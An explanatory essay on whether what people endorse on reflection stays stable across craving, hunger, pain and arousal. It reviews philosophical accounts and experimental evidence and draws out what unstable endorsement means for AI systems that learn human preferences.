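# How stable is what people endorse on reflection? Changes with emotional state, wording and time, and what they mean for AI that learns preferences

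## What is reflective endorsement, and how can it be unstable?

People have views about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she did not, and someone who loves hard physical work can be glad that they do. A person reflectively endorses a desire, a choice or a way of living when, after thinking it over, they approve of it as something that should guide them. Philosophers use this idea to explain self-government, especially how acting on one's own will differs from giving in to a compulsion. Some AI researchers use it as the standard that AI systems should serve, because what people approve of on reflection seems a safer guide than what they choose on impulse.

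That proposal assumes that the approval is fairly steady. Psychologists and economists have much evidence that what people want shifts with hunger, craving, mood, the wording of a question and time. There is less evidence that approval shifts too, and it is harder to interpret, partly because such a shift needs careful definition.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. Only humans seem to form second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires or be rid of them.

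Someone with a second-order desire wants to have a particular desire, but may not want to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how the craving felt. He wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it and may arrange things so that he cannot. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person all the way to action the person's "will", and wanting a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the desire that actually gets him working. The physician's wish to want the drug is not one, because he does not want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt holds that no one is a person without second-order volitions. He calls a creature that lacks them a "wanton", which may reason well about how to get what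 it wants but does not care which of its desires prevails.

Frankfurt illustrates the scheme with three addicts who share the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. It never does, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, but he does not care which one prevails. All three take the drug, so an observer could not tell from their drug use alone that only the willing addict endorses it.

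Frankfurt thought that people can be ambivalent, conflicted or self-deceived about their second-order desires, just as they can about their first-order ones. A person who cannot resolve such a conflict may end up with no second-order volition. So when someone gives different answers about what she endorses, she may have no settled endorsement yet, rather than one that changes.

Frankfurt says that a person may form these volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. Reflective endorsement requires more thought, as Christine Korsgaard describes in her Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). A person feels a strong impulse to act, steps back from it and asks, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" If the person decides that it is, they endorse it. Korsgaard finds a version of this test in David Hume, who applied it to human moral dispositions in general,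 and a more demanding one in Immanuel Kant, who thought that people must test each impulse as it arises. Stability is a pressing question for the Kantian version because a person who tests every impulse afresh, often in the heat of the moment, could easily reach different answers on different occasions.

### Watson's objection

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that the hierarchy of desires cannot explain why a desire about other desires should have any authority over them. Second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them won. Appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem again.

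Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this answer was arbitrary if the commitment is only a refusal to consider higher-order desires, and self-defeating if the commitment does settle the matter. In the second case, the important notion is commitment rather than the orders of desire, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Frankfurt later argued instead that what matters is a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance when they move her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*).

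Defenders of endorsement usually reply to Watson that it expresses what a person values. When the smoker sides with her wish to quit, she judges that not smoking is better, and that judgement, rather than a further wish, gives her wish to quit its authority. The abstract of *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* describes a similar view as influential. On that view, a person does what she genuinely values if she acts on a desire that she has endorsed at a higher level. The abstract also argues that the view should apply to beliefs but does not, and that it cannot distinguish the desires that happen to be someone's own from those she would need in order to be autonomous.

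Frankfurt's essay gives the reply little support, because he says in a footnote that second-order volitions "express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences". Watson gives it better support by separating valuing from desiring. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and yet see no value at all in doing it. In Watson's account, people mostly begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their wish for one desire to prevail over another follows from the answer. This seems the more natural description of someone giving up cigarettes. It also means that a study of endorsement should ask people what they judge best, rather than rely on asking which desires they would like to have.

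Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making for a good life. The difficulty with this definition is that a craving can never change anyone's values, since nothing a person says while she has the craving counts as evidence of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes other theories that also build a good deal of stability into the definition, by locating a person's point of view in her long-term plans or her relatively stable cares. Watson conceded that some desires make it hard to say what a person's values are, because they "color" her evaluations for as long as they last, so that she thinks their object worthwhile when, and only when, she has the desire.

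Endorsement here means the approval people give after thinking, whatever state they are in at the time. This definition leaves open whether endorsement is stable, so that evidence can settle it. Whether approval given in a calm state deserves more weight is a separate question about authority that needs its own argument.

### Four kinds of variation

When someone appears to have changed her mind, any of four things may have happened.

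- **Her wants changed.** This is a change in first-order preference, meaning what she wants or would choose now, whether or not she approves of wanting it.
- **Her endorsement changed.** She now approves, on reflection, of something that she disapproved of before, or the reverse.
- **Her forecast was wrong.** She mispredicted what she would want or what she would endorse. Psychologists call one common cause an empathy gap, a failure to grasp in one state what one will want or do in another.
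- **Her answers were noisy.** Asked the same question twice on the same quiet morning, she rates her resolve at six out of ten and then at seven, although nothing about her has altered.

The example of a smoker who has decided to quit shows how these can differ. On Monday morning she is in a cold state, free of strong bodily drives and emotions. By four in the afternoon she is in a hot state, craving nicotine, and she smokes. On Tuesday morning she is calm again. The table shows the two forms her endorsement could take on Monday afternoon.

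| Moment | What she wants | What she endorses | What she predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning, calm | Not to smoke; cigarettes hardly tempt her | Not smoking this afternoon | An easy day without a cigarette |
| Monday afternoon, craving | A cigarette, now | (a) Still not smoking, or (b) smoking this one | That the craving will not pass until she smokes |
| Tuesday morning, after the lapse | Not to smoke | Not having smoked on Monday afternoon | Another craving at four, and perhaps another lapse |

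Her wants change between Monday morning and Monday afternoon, but we cannot tell from that alone whether her endorsement changed. In version (a), she smokes while still thinking that she should not, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her Monday morning prediction was wrong, but a person can be wrong about what she will do without changing her view of what she should do. Her endorsement is unstable only if two cells in the endorsement column differ. That happens only in version (b), where she judges on Monday afternoon that smoking is the right choice and returns to her earlier view by Tuesday. When temptation changes what a person judges best, the change is called a judgment shift.

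The cells must also concern the same act. Watson points out that someone may think it worthwhile to eat when hungry, and may still think so when she is full. Similarly, a smoker might believe all day that a cigarette is worth having whenever her craving is severe. She would then turn down a cigarette at nine and approve of one at four without changing what she endorses. To find a real change, an investigator has to ask her at all three moments about smoking at four o'clock on Monday, with the craving as it was then. The investigator also needs repeated answers within each state. If her answers vary as much during one calm morning as they do between morning and afternoon, the difference between morning and afternoon is no evidence that craving had an effect.

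### Learning something, or only feeling differently

Suppose the smoker thought on Monday that an occasional cigarette was harmless, but on Wednesday a scan shows damage to her lungs, and she now endorses giving up altogether. Few people would think this change makes her endorsement a worse standard, because approval that no fact could alter would hardly be reflective. According to one family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, an autonomous person is someone who can change her mind when she discovers good reason to.

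The troublesome changes are those in which a person learns nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026) separate these changes from those due to learning by modeling beliefs and preferences as separate variables. They note that preferences can change over time even when outcomes and information stay the same, as when people plan to wait for a larger reward but change their minds once a smaller one is within reach. Let *E*(*x*; *s*, *i*) be a person's considered verdict on act *x* with information *i*, where *s* covers both her state and the date. Her endorsement is unstable in the narrow sense if *E*(*x*; *s*₁, *i*) differs from *E*(*x*; *s*₂, *i*) by more than the noise in her answers.

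Holding *i* fixed is hard because a craving may itself be informative. At four o'clock the smoker finds out how bad withdrawal feels, and she might reasonably conclude that she should quit more gradually. One rough test is whether she still thinks so on Tuesday, once the craving has passed. We would expect her to if she learned something from it, but not if the desire merely colored her judgement, in Watson's sense. The test can go wrong, since by Tuesday she may have forgotten how bad the craving was and abandoned a conclusion based on something she really did learn.

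### Why this matters to a preference learner

A preference learner is an AI system that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the estimate. Assistance games are one formal model of such a system. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A robot that took the smoker's behaviour at face value would have a cigarette ready for her at four. Relying on what she endorses on reflection is a possible remedy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced with the flourishing that comes from an informed, revisable commitment that a person endorses on reflection,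 and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds prompts for reflection into the dialogue through which users tell a language model what they prefer. But if the smoker's afternoon goes as in version (b), "do what she endorses" means withholding the cigarette at nine and giving it to her at four, so the standard provides no single target. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that once a model lets preferences change, the goal of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of the changing preferences count. Under their own definition, reflective endorsement depends on whether the person, in her final preference state, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. For the smoker, this means using her preferences on Tuesday morning, but only because the record stops on Tuesday; if it had stopped at four on Monday, the same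 definition would have favoured the cigarette.

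## How much do craving, hunger, pain and arousal change what people want?

Bodily states change what people want, sometimes a great deal, and people foresee only part of the change. Experimenters have studied this in opioid patients, smokers, office workers and women in labour. They usually ask people in one state what they would choose or pay for, then compare the answers with those given in another state.

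### Visceral factors

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug craving as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they change how desirable other things are. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. He distinguished them from tastes, which he described as stored information about how desirable different things are. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, whereas hunger comes and goes within hours, depends on circumstances such as the smell of cooking, and leaves no lasting change in the person.

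As a visceral factor such as hunger or craving grows stronger, people's attention narrows to whatever would relieve it. Cocaine users have told researchers that food, sleep, money and the people they love lose all significance during a binge. People also become more selfish, and more impatient for the thing they crave. Loewenstein expected the impatience to be limited to that thing, so a hungry person would find it harder to wait for food but no harder to wait for money.

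Later evidence on impatience is mixed. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (2022) reports that opioid withdrawal made 13 outpatients more impatient for money as well as heroin. That fits Loewenstein's prediction only if the patients saw the money as a way to buy drugs. Another review, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (2024), covers two studies of smokers. In one, 13 hours without nicotine made them more impatient for both cigarettes and money. In the other, 24 hours without it made them more impatient for money but not cigarettes, the reverse of what Loewenstein expected.

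Responding to a visceral factor can be sensible, as when someone who feels a little sleepy leaves work early. Loewenstein was concerned with stronger feelings. He proposed that as a feeling intensifies, the value people place on something, judging by their behaviour, moves further from the value they regard as being in their own interest. At the extreme, people stop making decisions at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

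He also proposed that people give too little weight to visceral factors they are not feeling at the moment, an error known as the empathy gap. A smoker who is calm underestimates how much she will want a cigarette once a craving starts. The error also occurs in the other direction, so during a craving she overestimates how much she will want one after it passes.

### How much craving adds to value

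Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018), in *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, exposed people to a particular high-calorie snack to make them crave it, then had them bid for snacks. The participants bid more for that snack, and also for other snacks to the extent that they found them similar to it. The effect had a half-life of less than an hour.

In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for 29 patients taking methadone, a substitute for heroin. Each patient first rated how likely each of 40 snacks and other consumer goods was to make them think of using drugs. For each patient, the researchers then chose 12 items that varied widely on this rating, with the drug-related items about as desirable in general as the rest. Patients bid up to $15 for one, three, five or eight units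 of each item in two sessions, one soon after a dose of methadone and the other about a day after the last dose, and rated their craving throughout. At the end of each session, the researchers picked one bid at random and settled it in a real auction, so patients had a reason to bid what the item was worth to them.

Patients generally bid less for items that reminded them of drugs, as one might expect of people in treatment, but craving weakened this reluctance. In the main statistical model, a patient who went from no craving to the strongest craving on the scale would bid about 70 cents more for an item with no connection to drugs, and about $1.90 more for an item with the strongest connection. The actual changes were smaller, because a day without methadone raised craving by only about a fifth of the scale. When the researchers allowed for differences between the two sessions, the extra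 effect on drug-related items shrank by a third and was barely statistically significant. Patients tended to be in a worse mood when they craved more, but bad mood did not have the same selective effect on their bids.

Both experiments suggest that craving multiplies value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose a calm person would pay $1 for one chocolate bar and $4 for five. If craving added 50 cents to any offer, she would pay $1.50 for one and $4.50 for five. If it multiplied value by 1.5, she would pay $1.50 for one and $6 for five. The bids followed the second pattern, with craving making the most difference for larger quantities. Biernacki and colleagues think this could help explain why drug-seeking escalates during craving, although their patients bid for ordinary goods, not heroin.

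### Predicting the value of a dose

*Altered states* (Badger, Bickel and colleagues, 2007) measured how much money an opioid itself was worth to 13 people who had been addicted to heroin and were now taking buprenorphine, another substitute. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive five days later. Their next regular dose would be overdue by then, so they could expect to be craving. They chose sometimes just before taking a dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after, when they were sated.

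*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that participants valued the future dose at a median of $35 when they were sated and $60 when they were craving. In another part of the study, where they chose between money and an immediate extra dose, those who were craving valued the dose at a median of $75. The difference between $35 and $60 matters most here because the future dose was the same and would arrive when the person was in the same condition, so only their state at the time of choosing had changed.

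Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed a formula for errors of this kind. They argued that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far, a tendency they called projection bias. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility, roughly the satisfaction, that a person gets from consuming *c* in state *s*. If she is now in a different state, *s*′, her prediction of that utility is

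*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − α)*u*(*c*, *s*) + α*u*(*c*, *s*′).

The prediction is a weighted average of what the thing will really be worth to her and what it would be worth if she stayed as she is. The weight on the second value, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes her tastes won't change.

In the buprenorphine study, *s* is the craving that participants would feel in five days. Those who were already craving had no change of state to imagine, so the formula treats their $60 as the correct value. Let *V* be the value of a dose to someone who is sated. The sated participants' $35 is then a mixture of $60 and *V*:

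35 = (1 − α)60 + α*V*, and therefore α = 25/(60 − *V*).

If a sated person places no value on another dose, *V* is zero and α is about 0.42. If *V* is $10, α is 0.5, and if *V* is $20, α is about 0.63. *V* is unlikely to be negative, so α is probably at least 0.42. This means that when sated participants tried to imagine their future craving, they adjusted their valuation at most 58 per cent of the way from its present level to the correct one.

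The $75 for an immediate dose does not change this minimum. That amount suggests that a five-day wait reduces the value of a dose by about a fifth. If the wait reduces *V* by the same proportion, α is still 0.42 when *V* is zero.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses medians from a tiny sample and treats dollars as a measure of utility. The 13 participants may also have been relatively good at staying off drugs. In the same six researchers' study of impatience in withdrawal, another 13 people started but did not continue, because they could not provide drug-free urine samples or did not come back. The pricing study may have lost people in the same way. Loewenstein and colleagues considered a single α too restrictive for general use. It would require someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine to be equally bad at imagining both conditions.

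The formula describes a person whose underlying preferences are consistent but who predicts them wrongly. A dose has one value to her when she is craving and another when she is sated, and both values can stay fixed for years. Her wrong predictions can still make her abandon her plans. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who takes up smoking and intends to quit at graduation. She underestimates how addiction will affect her, and she keeps smoking after she graduates.

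In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette et al., 2008), smokers underestimated how much they would value smoking during a craving if they made the prediction while their craving was low, but not if they were already craving. The study assigned 98 smokers to three groups. Two groups predicted how much they would value smoking at a later session where they would be craving, one while craving and the other while their craving was low. The third group attended only a high-craving session, for comparison.

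### Hunger and mistakes in both directions

Research on craving mostly examines calm people who underestimate a stronger state. With hunger, it is easier to test the opposite mistake as well. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose what they would like to receive a week later: fruit, or something less healthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The researchers also told them whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. Loewenstein and colleagues give these percentages choosing an unhealthy snack:

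| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Both groups chose more unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be hungry, so they took their future hunger into account. But their present hunger also affected the choice, though it should have been irrelevant to a snack they would eat in a week. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of people who would be equally hungry when choosing and when eating as true preferences. On that assumption, full employees should have chosen unhealthy snacks 78 per cent of the time for an afternoon when they would be hungry, but they did so only 56 per cent of the time. Hungry employees should have chosen them 26 per cent of the time for after lunch, when they would be full, but they did so 42 per cent of the time.

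Applying the projection-bias formula to these percentages gives an α of about 0.42 for people who were full and 0.31 for people who were hungry. The first figure matches the minimum from the buprenorphine study, probably by coincidence, because percentages of people choosing a snack are an even rougher measure of utility than dollars. The difference between the two figures doesn't mean much either. Each group had 50 people, so the difference reflects the choices of about three of them, and Read and van Leeuwen's statistical test found no sign that the two errors differed in size.

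*Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (Fisher and Rangel, 2013) offers a more direct comparison. Hungry and full people bid for foods that they would eat later, in either the same state or the other one. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. Both groups misjudged how much taste would matter to them, while their views of how healthy the food was contributed little to the errors. Fisher and Rangel concluded that the two errors deserve equal attention in public policy, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*. Their result also makes it harder to assume that what people want when calm should count for more simply because they forecast better then.

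The symmetry may not extend beyond snacks. Most people get hungry and full several times a day and have plenty of practice at imagining both. Read and van Leeuwen thought that unfamiliar states might be harder to anticipate from a calm one, and Badger and colleagues' participants made no choices about a future in which they would be sated. The two errors could differ a good deal for severe craving or pain.

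The snack study also shows that what people choose in advance is an imperfect measure of what they expect to want. The researchers returned a week later and let people choose again. Among those who had asked for fruit, 82 per cent of the people who were hungry and between 62 and 69 per cent of those who were full now took an unhealthy snack. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Some of the people who switched had been just as hungry when they first chose, so they had no unfamiliar state to imagine. Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, better explains their switch. Read and van Leeuwen compared them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They may have known they would want chocolate, and chosen fruit because they hoped to hold their future selves to a higher standard.

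### Pain and a preference that returns

Childbirth is the clearest case of a preference that reverses with a bodily state and then returns. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, studied women's preferences about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. Loewenstein recounts that most of the women made a non-binding decision during pregnancy to avoid it. Once they were in pain during labour, most of them changed their minds. After the birth, their preferences moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia. This reversal is easier to interpret than a change in what someone would like to eat at different times of day, because the women were considering pain relief during labour each time.

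Christensen-Szalanski attributed the change to the way people discount the future, giving much more weight to relief as it becomes immediate. Loewenstein objected that if this were so, some women would have changed their minds shortly before labour, as the pain drew near, and none did. He thought the pain itself was responsible. His objection has some force but does not settle the matter, because if people give extra weight only to what is happening right now, the change would come when the pain began on either explanation.

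The women may also have changed their minds because they learned how much labour hurts. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how painful it would be. But women who had already given birth also changed their minds during labour, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. The women returned to their earlier preference after the birth, as the smoker returned to her earlier view on Tuesday, which also suggests that the feeling had an effect only while it lasted.

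The women may instead have learned that anaesthesia was the better choice and then forgotten why. Loewenstein proposed that people gradually forget how strongly a visceral factor affected them, until their past behaviour seems puzzling. He noted that ex-addicts often return to a drug believing they can use a little safely, and that Alcoholics Anonymous keeps the memory of addiction fresh by having members listen to newcomers describe their recent miseries. When a mother changes her mind after the birth and plans to avoid anaesthesia next time, we can't tell from that alone whether she is returning to what she really prefers or no longer remembers the pain well enough to judge.

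### Sexual arousal

The evidence on arousal is weaker because it consists of what people say they would do. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their sexual preferences and their willingness to take sexual risks. Of these, 24 answered once while aroused and at least once while not aroused, on different days. When aroused, they said they were more willing to have unsafe sex and found most of the sexual activities they were asked about more appealing.

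Twelve of the men answered while calm, then while aroused, then while calm again. Their two sets of calm answers, including their predictions about themselves, were statistically indistinguishable. As with the women in labour, the change seems to have passed with the state. With so few men, the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that tried to replicate the study with 91 men and women, found that arousal affected decisions about sex less than in the original. The thesis used explicit video clips and imagined romantic situations, so the difference could be due to its method, or the original study could have overestimated the effect. Participants' reports of their own arousal also did not match the physiological measurements, so it is hard to know how aroused they were.

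### Wanting and approving

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people wanted or what they predicted they would want. The methadone patients' bids measured how much they would pay for an item at that moment, but not whether they approved of paying that much. Similarly, a craving participant who would give up $60 for a dose of buprenorphine might have thought it well worth the money or wished that he could turn it down.

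Loewenstein's theory allows for the second possibility, since it separates the value people act on from the value they regard as in their interest. One of his examples is Charlie T., a former heroin user who had stayed off the drug for a long time. An irresistible craving sent Charlie rushing out of his house to find heroin, although he knew at the time that this was disastrous for him.

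## Does craving change the endorsement, or only the desire?

Charlie T. acted against his own judgement. Philosophers have built one account of giving in around cases like his, in which the person's endorsement stands but a strong desire overrides it. Other people who give in seem to believe at the time that they are making the right choice. On a second account, built around these cases, their judgement about what is best changes. Some people hardly seem to consider their reasons for abstaining. On a third account, they still accept those reasons but stop attending to them while they decide.

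Craving clearly makes endorsement unstable only if it changes what people endorse as well as what they desire. Diary studies of smokers suggest that a general commitment to quitting usually survives a craving. They provide much less evidence about whether smokers come to approve of the particular cigarette they are about to smoke.

### A desire that overrides the endorsement

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is the extreme case of the first account, because nothing he thinks about his craving changes what he does. Holton and Berridge (2014) defend a milder version. They think that addictive drugs disrupt how people form desires, so that someone can want a drug far more than the pleasure it gives her would explain. The desire can persist even when she judges that she should not take the drug, but she can still resist it with willpower. Holton and Berridge point out that anaesthetists and airline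 pilots who must pass frequent random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at giving up.

The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that overpowering desire explains most lapses. Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, notes that addicts buy less of a drug when its price rises, and that alcoholics still respond to price after a first drink. Most addicts eventually quit, many of them without help. Withdrawal also cannot explain why some people lapse months or years after it has ended. These facts are hard to reconcile with an irresistible craving, but they are consistent with Holton and Berridge's account, which requires only a craving that the person could have resisted but did not.

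### A judgement that shifts

The main term of the second account, "judgment-shift", also comes from Holton. According to Levy, he uses it for cases where someone revises a resolution too hastily in response to the very things it was meant to withstand. For example, a smoker might resolve not to smoke however stressful work becomes, then decide after a stressful day that one cigarette would be reasonable. Her judgment has shifted even though she has learned nothing that she did not take into account when she made the resolution.

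Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, argues that many addicts who lapse go through such a shift and later return to their earlier view. They never hold the two judgements at once. His main evidence is how much planning a lapse can take. Someone may have to find money, invent a story for her family, contact a dealer, drive to meet him and find somewhere private before she can take the drug. Levy finds it implausible that a desire could make her take all these steps against her better judgement, and concludes that, for the time being, she judges that taking the drug is best.

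That conclusion goes further than the evidence. To carry out a plan, a person needs an intention and some idea of how to fulfil it, but she doesn't have to approve of what she is doing. People can carefully plan an affair or a burglary while despising themselves throughout.

Levy also proposes a mechanism, which begins with the dopamine system in the midbrain. In classic experiments, monkeys' dopamine surged when they received an unexpected squirt of fruit juice. Once they had learned that a light or tone came before the juice, their dopamine surged at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, dopamine fell below its resting level. Dopamine therefore seems to track the difference between what the animal expected and what happened, which researchers call a prediction error.

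With an ordinary reward, the prediction error disappears as the animal learns what to expect. But addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so each dose registers as an unexpected reward no matter how many times a person has taken the drug. Her dopamine system never learns what the drug is really worth to her. Anything she associates with the drug, such as a friend she used to take it with, then sets off a dopamine surge too.

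The next steps depend on a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. When the recovering addict meets her friend, the world appears much better than her brain had predicted. If unconscious processes cannot account for the error, the revision reaches her conscious beliefs. At first she thinks only that it would be fun to spend some time together, and doesn't connect this with drugs. The friend then takes her somewhere that she associates more strongly with the drug, which causes another error and another revision. Levy calls this series of revisions the "garden path". The addict judges that taking the drug is best, at least on this occasion, only at the end of it. On this account, called the belief oscillation hypothesis, the new judgement lasts only as long as the cues that support it, so she returns to her earlier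 judgement when her surroundings change.

She also needs a way to reconcile the new judgement with her resolution. Levy draws on Holton's observation that resolutions have unstated exceptions. Someone who has resolved to go jogging every morning can reasonably stay at home if her partner is ill. Nobody can list every exception in advance, so it is easy to invent one, such as that today was unusually stressful or that refusing would hurt a friend's feelings. Levy thinks these excuses may contribute to the lapse, since a person who could not find one might keep her resolution. Unstated exceptions also make it hard to tell whether the smoker's judgement has shifted, because her resolution may have allowed for a truly terrible day all along.

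Levy acknowledges that the theory of the predicting brain is still speculative, and that dopamine may adapt to drugs more than his mechanism requires. Some studies have found that cues for drugs and cues for other rewards produce surges of similar size. If so, he says, the system is working normally, and an addict's change of judgement is the same kind of thing as anyone else's weakness of will. The neuroscience also doesn't show whether prediction errors alter judgements at all. *The informational dysregulation framework of addiction (IDFA)*, a 2026 model of relapse in opioid addiction, relies on much the same dopamine research to explain why patients know better and do the same thing anyway. That description fits the first account more closely than Levy's.

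### Reasons that drop out of view

Burdman (2026), in *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making*, agrees with Levy that people with addictions usually decide to use drugs and know what they are doing. But he attributes their decisions to biased attention rather than a drastic change in their values. When someone with an addiction deliberates, reasons for using come to mind more easily and she dwells on them longer. This leaves little room for her reasons against using, which have no effect on the decision when she isn't attending to them. If asked, she would still say that her health mattered.

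There is good evidence for parts of this process. Drug-related sights draw the attention of people with addictions, and thoughts about drugs tend to hold it. Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers (2024), in *Biased choice and incentive salience*, similarly argue that options compete for attention and that people then act to get the option that wins. Burdman concedes that the evidence is indirect, because the experiments do not follow anyone through a decision to use a drug. The bias is also not limited to addiction. Anderson (2016), in *What is Abnormal About Addiction-Related Attentional Biases?*, cites research in which arbitrary images captured ordinary people's attention after becoming associated with a reward. If Burdman is right about addiction, people who are merely hungry or tempted could stop attending to their reasons in the same way.

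The three accounts lead to different predictions about what a smoker who has resolved to quit would say during a craving, just before she gives in.

| Account | Asked whether smoking this cigarette is best | Asked again after a reminder of her reasons for quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Desire overrides endorsement | "No, but I'm going to smoke it" | The same answer |
| Judgement shifts | "Yes, this once" | Still yes, with an excuse for setting those reasons aside |
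| Attention is captured | Perhaps yes, because only the reasons for smoking come to mind | "No", at least while she keeps the reminder in mind |

She would give the same answer the next morning on all three accounts, so we can't tell from her regret which of them was true. The question also has to be about this particular cigarette. A smoker whose judgement has shifted could sincerely say that she still intends to quit, since smoking "just this once" is compatible with quitting tomorrow.

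### How steady are smokers' attitudes and intentions?

Diary studies come closest to asking smokers these questions in daily life. In *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes*, Rebar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) collected 15,614 smartphone surveys from 348 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. For two weeks, participants logged their cigarettes and answered a short survey after several of them each day. One question asked whether smoking felt bad or good "right now", on a scale from 1 to 7. On 44.5 per cent of days, the highest and lowest answers were about 2.2 points apart on average. On another 28 per cent, the answers hardly changed, and the remaining days fell in between.

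Random variation alone could produce a difference of 2.2 points. The smokers completed about six surveys a day, and the highest and lowest of six answers will be fairly far apart even if the answers vary at random. If a smoker's attitude stayed the same all day and her answers strayed from it with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the expected difference would be about 2.2. Some of the movement was probably real, but the study cannot separate it from noise. The survey question is also ambiguous, because a cigarette can feel good to someone who disapproves of smoking it. Rebar and colleagues say that researchers still need to separate these attitudes from craving and mood.

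The same surveys asked people how motivated they were to quit. Here the answers given within a day had an intraclass correlation of 0.80. This statistic measures how much of the variation in a set of answers comes from differences between groups of answers, such as those given by different people. Let *B* be the variance of people's averages, and let *W* be the variance of each person's answers around her own average. Then

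ICC = *B*/(*B* + *W*).

Suppose three smokers rate their motivation twice. The first answers 1 and 3, the second 3 and 5, and the third 5 and 7. Their averages are 2, 4 and 6, so the variance between smokers, *B*, is 2.67. Each answer is one point from that person's average, so the variance within each smoker, *W*, is 1. The intraclass correlation is 2.67/3.67, or 0.73. Now suppose the smokers are more alike and answer 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 6. Each smoker's rating still changes by two points, but *B* falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.40. A high correlation can therefore mean that each person's answers are steady, or only that people differ a lot from one another.

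So a correlation of 0.80 does not show that motivation moved less than attitudes did. The first three smokers in the example have a correlation nearly as high, though each of them moves by two points. The study grouped answers by day, so about a fifth of the variation in motivation arose within days.

Jones and Schüz (2021), in *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking*, had 46 daily smokers in Germany rate their agreement with "I intend to quit smoking" on a 10-point scale over three weeks. The intraclass correlation was 0.84. In their model, the variance was 5.84 between people and 1.17 within them, so a smoker's answers typically differed from their own average by about 1.1 points. But a quarter of the participants always reported no intention to quit. If they contributed nothing to the variance within people, the typical difference for everyone else would be about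 1.25 points. That is still modest, and some of it must be noise.

Jones and Schüz also found that participants were more likely to be smoking when other people were smoking nearby, but their intention to quit was not reliably lower at those moments. If Levy's hypothesis is right, cues like these should change a smoker's judgement. The result fits the first account better, but it is weak evidence against Levy's because the question was about quitting in general.

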